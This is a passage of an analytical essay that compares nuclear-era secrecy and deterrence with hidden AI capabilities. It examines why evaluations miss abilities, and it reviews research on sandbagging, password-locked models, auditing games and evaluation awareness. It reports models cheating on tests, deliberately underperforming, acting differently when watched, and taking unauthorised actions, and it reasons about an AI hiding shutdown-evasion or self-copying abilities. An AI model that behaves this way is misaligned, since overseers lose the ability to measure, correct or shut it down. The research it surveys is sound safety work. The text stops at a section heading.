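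In 1983, after a Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Green and Long explained in their earlier article that the method of interception was useful but hardly unique, and that the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. The reported American methods of disabling North Korean missiles before launch would be much riskier to reveal. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploited, it could repair them, and the United States would lose both the weapon and any threat based on it.

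Announcing such a weapon without proving that it exists may achieve nothing, because the enemy has good reason to suspect a bluff. A state can sometimes avoid this problem by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) makes this point in *Article Review 145*, arguing against *Conceal or Reveal?* that disclosure need not be all or nothing. Green and Long's 2017 article had already described an example, the American deception over stealth aircraft in the 1980s.

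The United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes adds that extreme secrecy also has a military drawback, since a weapon may fail when it is needed if its operators have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

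### Perimeter and the Soviet biological weapons

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but has not yet told the Americans. A rogue American general orders an attack, which knowledge of the machine might have prevented. Green and Long point out that the machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, so the secrecy gained the Soviets nothing.

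The real Soviet Union built something similar, a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. According to the Modern War Institute essay, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority down if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. Perimeter entered service unannounced in the mid-1980s, and the Western public learned of it only in the early 1990s. It could not have deterred an American planner who had never heard of it.

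Because Perimeter was secret, it lost much of its value as a threat. But the secrecy did not mislead the Americans into thinking they could attack safely, since they could see the ordinary Soviet missile force and already had plenty to fear from it. Perimeter may still have made war less likely through its effect on Soviet leaders. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his own death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

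The Soviet biological weapons programme had a stronger reason for secrecy. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then expanded its research behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention did not provide for inspections, and a weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory from above. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth about the accident but did not grasp the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

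The Soviet Union could not use its secret biological weapons as a threat without admitting a treaty violation. Secrecy kept Western governments from preparing vaccines, demanding explanations or threatening a response to the programme itself. But it left American nuclear forces intact, so the United States could have retaliated for a biological attack without knowing in advance how much anthrax the Soviets had, provided it could tell who was responsible. A hidden weapon lets its owner do more harm, but it weakens an existing threat of retaliation only if it helps the owner avoid that retaliation.

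### Secret attacks on command networks

Gartzke and Lindsay examine a secret that would weaken deterrence. Nuclear forces depend on command networks: the sensors that detect an attack, the centres where leaders decide, and the links that carry their orders. An attacker who broke into such a network might blind the sensors or block a launch order. If the attacker revealed this advantage, the victim would repair the weakness. The attacker would therefore keep it secret, and the victim would go on relying on a deterrent that no longer worked.

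In a crisis, the attacker would see no need to back down, and the victim would stand firm because it still believed its missiles would work. Gartzke and Lindsay describe how the outcome depends on whether an attack has succeeded and what the victim has noticed.

| What the victim detects | Network is sound | Network is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stable deterrence | War becomes more likely |
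| A breach it cannot repair | The opponent can bluff | The attacker can coerce the victim |
| A breach it repairs | Suspicion grows | Suspicion grows |

In the middle row, the victim might also fire its weapons for fear of losing them. But learning of the breach could lead it to compromise, because it would know it was weaker than it had thought. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore consider an unnoticed breach more dangerous.

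They suspect that the United States has pursued such attacks before. According to East German intelligence, an American programme of the 1980s called CANOPY WING included plans to short-circuit Soviet communications with tiny carbon fibres and to imitate commanders' voices by computer. The evidence is thin, but the incentive is clear, because such an attack could limit the damage if deterrence failed, even though preparing it makes failure more likely.

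*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people behave when they have, or face, a cyber weapon likely to stop nuclear launches. In a wargame, 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned each team to be told that it had the weapon, that its neighbour did, that both did, or that neither did.

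In the more severe of two scenarios, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Among teams that had the cyber weapon and no weakness of their own, 82 per cent used it and 21 per cent used nuclear weapons. Among teams with both the weapon and the weakness, 11 per cent used nuclear weapons, and no team without the cyber weapon did. Players trusted the weapon even though they were told in their briefing that nobody knew how long it would work, and about 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway.

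Teams that knew of a weakness in their own network tended to be more cautious about nuclear use. But some of them proposed giving launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems, which increases the danger of an accident. One such team planned to tell the neighbour about the change, avoiding the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union keeps its automatic doomsday device secret.

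The results support Gartzke and Lindsay's account of the attacker, although 21 per cent is only about half a dozen teams. The results do not test their account of the victim. Every team with a weakness knew about it, and no team played a live opponent, so the game could not show what happens when two confident governments confront each other and one of them is wrong.

### When both sides expect deception

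The caution of the vulnerable teams suggests that doubt can sometimes be useful. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has considered a world in which deception usually defeats detection. The Modern War Institute essay quotes him as saying that such a world seems incompatible with the usual Western idea of strategic stability, but that its consequences are "far from obvious". The essay suggests that pervasive uncertainty might weaken the incentive to strike first. An attacker who suspects that half its targets are decoys cannot be confident of destroying the enemy's forces. The same uncertainty might encourage arms races and more aggressive spying.

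Whether uncertainty can strengthen deterrence depends on who is uncertain. Doubt about whether an attack will work restrains the attacker. A secret breach of the victim's command network has the opposite effect, because it makes the attacker more confident while the victim remains as confident as before.

### The nearest match to a hidden AI capability

A hidden capability is something an AI system can do that its evaluators have not seen it do, whatever the reason. In nuclear terms, it is a secret about quality. Counting the running copies of a system and locating the computers they run on would not reveal it, just as counting silos did not reveal the accuracy of the missiles inside.

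A hidden AI capability can resemble different nuclear secrets, depending on what it is for. An unsuspected ability to design pathogens would be like the Soviet biological programme. The system could do more harm, but humans could still shut it down. An unsuspected ability to disable the off-switch, or to copy itself to computers that humans do not control, would be like a secret breach of a command network. Humans would keep threatening a shutdown they could no longer carry out. The system would also have a reason to hide this ability, because humans who discovered it would try to fix the weakness.

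Hidden submarines steadied deterrence between two sides that could each still punish the other. Copies of an AI system on unknown computers also survive because nobody can find them. But if shutdown is the main threat humans have, a system that hides its copies escapes punishment while humans have no comparable protection.

The breach of a command network is therefore the closest match for the AI capabilities that matter most to deterrence. But a state that breaks into a network knows what it has done, whereas an AI system might have an ability that neither it nor its evaluators have discovered. Until the system discovers that ability, it can't be confident of a secret advantage.

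## Why tests can miss what an AI system can do

Evaluators can overlook an ability even when an AI system makes no attempt to hide it. They may run the system with software that holds it back, or give it a test too easy to register the top of its range. Even if they measure it accurately, they may not know what the score implies about a conflict. (Systems that deliberately do badly on tests are a separate problem.)

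### From a set of tasks to a score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit METR, describes one from start to finish. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. To find out how hard the tasks are, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take.

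The testers then connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it the task, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. They try the harness on a small practice set and fix any failures caused by the setup. This is part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, software and training to bring out a model's best performance. Next they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, limiting its time and the amount of text it can process. Finally, they check the runs for cheating and calculate a score. All this usually takes at least one or two weeks.

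A success is good evidence that the model can do the task, unless it cheated or had seen the answer in training, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't. The harness may have been unsuitable, the limits too tight, or the model unlucky. A model that succeeds on 30 per cent of its attempts at a task still has about a 12 per cent chance of failing six times in a row. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do on those tasks with the best possible setup, but not on how well it would do at messier work outside the test.

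By 1968, photo interpreters could rule out new Soviet missile complexes because CORONA satellites had photographed the territory where any would have been built. Evaluators have no map of everything a model might be able to do, so they cannot tell how much of it their tests have covered.

### The same model with two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of them.

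With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's internal reasoning from one step to the next, and condensed long conversations so that Astra could keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

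| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, but 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

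The two figures show how much a score can depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize published both on the same day, so the difference does not show that Astra improved. Nor does it mean that either score is wrong. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models. Many people missed this distinction. News reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

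To decide whether a threat will deter a system, humans need to know what the system could do with the best available setup. The higher figure is closer to that, but it may still be too low. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third setup that let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted where guards would move. A system that can write its own tools may make up for some of what a poor harness lacks.

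Two months before the Astra results, OpenAI found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later saw a large effect from the same kind of change in its own tests of Astra.

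OpenAI looked for a problem with the harness because it already believed that Sol was good at difficult reasoning. The company credits Sol with solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, so the low score was puzzling. Evaluators who knew nothing else about the model might have accepted the score.

Evaluators also cannot correct for poor elicitation by adding a fixed percentage to the score, because the gain from better elicitation varies. The change of settings tripled Sol's score. It multiplied Astra's score by about 1.6 at maximum effort and by more than five at low effort. Further training on similar tasks might raise scores again, but outside testers often have little time to try it. METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access for its preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks.

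### Models that reach the end of the scale

A test also fails to measure a model that can do nearly everything in it. The best-documented case is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. The length is the time a human expert needs, and the model itself usually works several times faster. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

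*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human the time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

To estimate *h* accurately, testers need some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Suppose that *b* is 1 and the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours. If a model solves three out of five of these, the formula gives a horizon of 24 hours. If it solves four, the horizon is 64 hours. If it solves all five, there is no upper limit on the horizon. METR fits its curve to all the tasks together, which makes the estimate steadier than in this example, but a few long tasks still affect it greatly.

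In January 2026, METR (2026) warned that its tests contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

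When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In May, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

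These margins are much wider than McNamara's. In his projection of Soviet missile launchers five years ahead, the top of the range was about one and a half times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top was 13 times the bottom, even though the estimate was of a model that already existed. METR had been measuring a doubling of the horizon about every four months, and at that pace it would take 15 months to go from the bottom of the range to the top.

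GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how the testers treated these attempts.

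| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a task, the attempt does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as either a failure or a success requires assuming the answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it needed most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time human work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

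For someone trying to deter an AI system, its cheating on a test may be more informative than its score. A model that gets into a test's hidden files has shown some skill at evading restrictions, which could help it avoid a shutdown. METR's usual method counts such cheating as a failure at the task.

Other tests have also become too easy to show further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The programmer Simon Willison, going through OpenAI's published scores, lists 42.4 per cent for Astra on a similar test called ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench and 30.3 per cent on ExploitGym. A model better at hacking than Astra could score higher on ExploitGym but not on ExploitBench.

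METR has since extended its scale. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of Astra and other recent models at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months.

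The 16-hour ceiling was therefore temporary, and testers can raise the next one by writing harder tasks, but they will have to keep doing so. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, tasks ten times as long would be enough for only about another year. Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate, because someone must either pay experts to spend weeks on them or estimate how long they would take.

Some of the new tasks have no answer that can be checked automatically. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's account suggests that such tasks still leave plenty of room for stronger models to score higher, though the scores depend on human judges.

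### From a score to the outcome of a conflict

McNamara could convert a number of weapons into an estimate of damage. He based his estimate that 400 warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population on the known effects of large explosions and on where people lived. The result was uncertain, but planners could calculate how much destruction each extra warhead added. To threaten punishment, McNamara needed to know how much harm the surviving American weapons would do, but he didn't have to predict who would win a war.

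Threatening to shut down an AI system is different because humans would have to find the running copies and switch them off while the system resisted. The probability of success, *p* in the deterrence inequality, therefore depends on the skill of both sides.

The percentage of test tasks an AI system solves is not enough to calculate the probability that a real attack would succeed. Suppose that a system succeeds in half its attempts to break into a certain kind of computer, and that the attempts are independent. If it can try ten times and nobody notices the failures, its chance of getting in at least once is 99.9 per cent. If the defenders notice the first failure and lock it out, the chance is 50 per cent. If its plan requires five successful break-ins in a row, the chance is about 3 per cent. The test score is the same in all three cases, but the chance of success also depends on how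 alert the defenders are and how many failures the plan can survive.

Results on METR's original tasks were not enough to answer those questions. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes a comparison of the tasks with real work by METR's own researchers. None of the tasks involved competing or cooperating with other autonomous agents, few required using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalized mistakes. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what we can learn from the measurements at all. That goes too far, since a model that completes longer tasks than its predecessor on the same test has probably improved at something. But his criticism is strong against using the scores to predict a conflict, where opponents, shortages and serious mistakes are all normal.

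Test scores may also exaggerate the danger. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared time horizons based on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of tasks of that length without human help in October. By contrast, recent models are supposed to succeed about half the time at a week's work on METR's tasks.

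Real work often has unclear goals and depends on unwritten knowledge, and an attack on human defences would probably share some of these difficulties. Humans who judged an AI system by its benchmark scores might therefore overestimate it. If they relied on its average performance at work, they might instead underestimate it, because an attacker that knows its own strengths can choose a plan that uses them. TechRadar, for example, gives success rates for OpenAI's agents that range from 25 per cent at writing software to run and serve models to 79 per cent at monitoring training runs.

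### What a steady trend leaves open

One reply is that nobody needs an exact measurement of each model, because AI capabilities improve at a steady rate. The horizon on METR's original chart doubled about every four months. If that continued for a year, the best models would have a horizon about eight times as long as today's. A model far stronger than its predecessors would visibly depart from the trend on at least some tests.

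METR used this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no reliable time horizon estimate for the model, but other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Using the trend was sensible because it gave the testers an approximate upper limit on Sol's abilities when their own test could not.

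A trend in test scores is less useful for detecting poor elicitation. If testers have used poor harnesses for every model, the scores can rise smoothly even though they are all too low. A better harness might then reveal abilities that several generations of models already had.

The rate of progress can also change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of that progress. The calculation included models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders could not have checked it with their own tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers tasks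 that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, whereas the superpowers could check a launcher count with their own satellites.

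Even an accurate trend describes an average over many tasks, and a particular ability can improve much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, both with the Standard harness. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change", although METR's horizons reportedly stayed on their exponential trend. Forecasts based on training compute have the same limitation if they predict only average performance.

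Dangerous abilities may be especially likely to improve suddenly because many of them require a long series of steps. Suppose an AI system needs 20 steps to copy itself to an outside computer, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it will succeed in about 1 per cent of attempts. Its success rate rises to 12 per cent if it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent at 99 per cent. Evaluators who tested only the complete task would see almost every attempt fail until the system was already reliable at each step. Testing the steps separately would give them more warning, but only if they had guessed which steps the system would use.

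## AI systems that hold back when tested

An AI system is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. A low score does not prove sandbagging, because the system may lack the ability, refuse to answer, or perform below its ability because testers used a poor prompt or harness.

Refusals are the easiest of these to spot, because the model openly declines to help. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI as saying that it looks for refusals in tests of dangerous knowledge and counts each one as a success, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. But OpenAI cannot make the same correction for wrong answers, because the model might give one deliberately or because it doesn't know the right answer.

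To sandbag, a system needs a reason to do badly, the ability to recognise the tests that matter, and enough control over its performance to fail at things it can do. Models often recognise tests without prompting, but researchers have mostly seen deliberate failure in models that they instructed or trained to fail, or gave a reason to fail.

### What models have done so far

Teun van der Weij and colleagues formalised sandbagging for AI evaluations in a 2024 paper. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model then gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under ordinary instructions. This showed that it could control its performance, but the researchers had told it to underperform and given it the reason.

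*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment in which nobody told the model to fail. The model's assigned goal was to advance mathematical research, and it learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

OpenAI's o3 has sandbagged without being assigned a goal. In a 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe a question-answering test in which researchers told the model that it was being tested and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, but did not tell it to avoid that outcome. The released version of o3 underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, up from 1.7 per cent at an earlier stage of training. OpenAI thinks the model was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences of a high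 score.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, varied how much they told a model. The fullest instructions said that the model was in training, encouraged it to think strategically and gave it a plan for underperforming. On questions about hazardous biology, these instructions lowered Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When told only that they were in training, most models answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid spreading harmful information. Those wrong answers would mislead an evaluator just as badly as strategic underperformance.

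In a further experiment, twelve models had to discover the facts about their training from files that the researchers had planted in their working environment. Another AI model read their reasoning and judged whether they had underperformed to influence that training. It judged that they had in 17.9 per cent of trials with the least informative files and 23.3 per cent with the most informative ones. Many models reasoned about their training but did not then underperform. Jang and colleagues concluded that current models can sandbag in this way when given enough information but do not do it spontaneously.

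In these experiments, researchers never caught a model sandbagging on an ordinary test for a reason nobody had given it. That is reassuring only if they would have noticed such sandbagging.

### Looking for sandbaggers that someone has planted

Like the Cold War analysts Amrom Katz worried about, evaluators cannot know how much concealment they have missed. But they can partly remedy this, as those analysts could not, by building a model with a hidden ability and seeing whether their methods find it.

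Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced a way to measure how much ability a tester misses when a model holds back. They trained a capable model to answer as a much weaker one would unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers can use the password to measure the model's real ability, then compare it with what a tester finds without the password.

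*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, using models of this kind. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest, but the red team gave Baobab and Maple odd habits to make them look suspicious.

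In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, examine their internal activity and try different prompts. It could also compare each model with a small one it knew to be honest. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to sixteen correct demonstrations from a stronger model. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

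| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy. In the second phase, training exposed Cedar and cleared Maple, but the team still wrongly flagged the other two honest models. The team's stated probabilities may exaggerate its confidence, because to win it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging.

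An honest model can easily attract suspicion, as Yew did. Yew was a copy of the small model the blue team already trusted, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to do better, so ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked suspicious. Missile-gap analysts made a similar error when they expected a large Soviet force and discounted the evidence that it was small.

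The methods varied in usefulness:

- **Reading the answers** failed against Cedar and raised false alarms about honest models. An AI agent that helped with the reading thought Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent was suspiciously close to half.
- **Changing the prompt** was also misleading. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, in the hope that only sandbaggers would improve much. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did.
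- **Probes** are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.
- **Training on a correct demonstration** worked best. It raised Cedar's scores sharply on the tasks where Cedar had been holding back.

Later research gives more reason to be cautious about probes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites a finding that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

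Asking a model whether it sandbags is not reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports several models' answers to eleven yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not sandbag, falsely confessed on three, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on six. Three other honest models answered all eleven correctly.

The blue team had done better in a trial game against simpler models, catching one of the two sandbaggers and flagging no honest models. Its later failure therefore reflects the red team's efforts to defeat it, and a model that began sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might have to reason about when to fail, and evaluators could read that reasoning. But the model might be harder to catch if it adapted to the evaluators' methods. With ten models and one blue team, the games are too small to give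 an error rate.

The error rate matters because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 50 models out of 1,000 sandbag, and a method catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 20 per cent of the honest models. It will flag 45 sandbaggers and 190 honest models, so fewer than one in five flagged models will be sandbagging.

### How models recognise a test

The Soviets could hide a missile under a roof, but the missile did not behave differently when a satellite passed overhead. To find out whether it worked, they had to fly it, and a realistic flight gave the Americans a realistic measurement. By contrast, testers judge an AI system by its outputs, which it can change if it recognises the test. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a similar case, Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions in laboratory tests. Volkswagen's engineers planned that deception, whereas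 a sandbagging model might choose to deceive without its developers' knowledge.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than in real use. Researchers can look for it in the model's written reasoning, ask the model directly, or examine its internal activity. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses the first two methods, measuring how often models mention a test unprompted and how well they recognise one when asked.

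Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked twelve models to tell them apart. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means it ranked about one pair in nine wrongly. The newest model from each of the three big developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) did better than its predecessors.

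The choice of records affects the result. All the models rated real conversations with Claude models as less like tests than those with GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues found that the model behind a conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. They treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This holds only if the model answers honestly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ruled out sandbagging on tests of evaluation awareness too.

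Evaluators who examine a model's internal activity don't have to trust its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models it covers. This method requires access to the model's internals, which developers of the leading closed models rarely give outsiders.

### How often models mention being tested

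The most cited measurement comes from joint work that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published in September 2025. They followed a model through an experimental training run for o3 that rewarded success at difficult tasks. Hobbhahn (2025), who works at Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the share of samples in which the model reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, and that the model regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

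The rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent occurred on alignment tests, which check how a model behaves. The figure stayed at zero on capability tests, but it covered only remarks about being in an alignment test. When the researchers counted any reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight, they found an increase on capability tests too.

The table shows this result alongside figures for more recent models. The figures for the three GPT models are Apollo's, as reported by the trade site Forkast.

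| Model | Samples in which the model mentioned being tested | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental run, start to end | 2% to 20.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, over its training | 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues, from Anthropic's system card |
| A GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 43% | Forkast |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | Forkast |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 41.1% | Forkast |

These figures come from different tests and settings, so they do not form a single trend. The rate can vary widely even for one model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hobbhahn gives 1 or 2 per cent, while Li and colleagues cite Apollo's finding of up to a third of runs on tests for scheming.

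A lower figure may also just mean that the model mentions tests less often. In one OpenAI test, which checks whether a model will falsify records, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 per cent in the experimental run to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

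A model's remarks about being tested can also be wrong. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) examines unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a cyber evaluation. It reports that some models claim to be in a simulation even in real use, and recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real.

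Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model may recognise that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and tells readers to take the model's evaluation awareness into account.

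### Why awareness does not prove concealment

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, or may try harder. In experiments Hobbhahn describes, a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about evaluation from its reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's statements about being tested have little effect on what it does. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

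All of this research is about conduct, and a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being watched is not necessarily hiding an ability. To test for sandbagging, researchers can give a model the same task with and without a reason to fail. OpenAI did this with the o3 test by reversing the threshold, so that a low score, rather than a high one, would block deployment. Over the training run, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the version that rewarded failure.

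*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a similar test, using harmless questions about data analysis. The model reads that it has answered ten questions correctly, and that one more correct answer will lead developers to remove its ability to sabotage research, which will seriously damage its other abilities. Evaluators can then see whether it is willing to sandbag, or fail on purpose, even if they don't know the limits of its dangerous abilities.

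A model that recognises tests imperfectly may also show its full ability in a test it mistakes for real use. If it mistook one test in ten for real use, and its mistakes were independent, the probability of at least one mistake in twenty tests would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. However, tests from the same laboratory tend to look alike, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise others.

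### Recovering an ability by training

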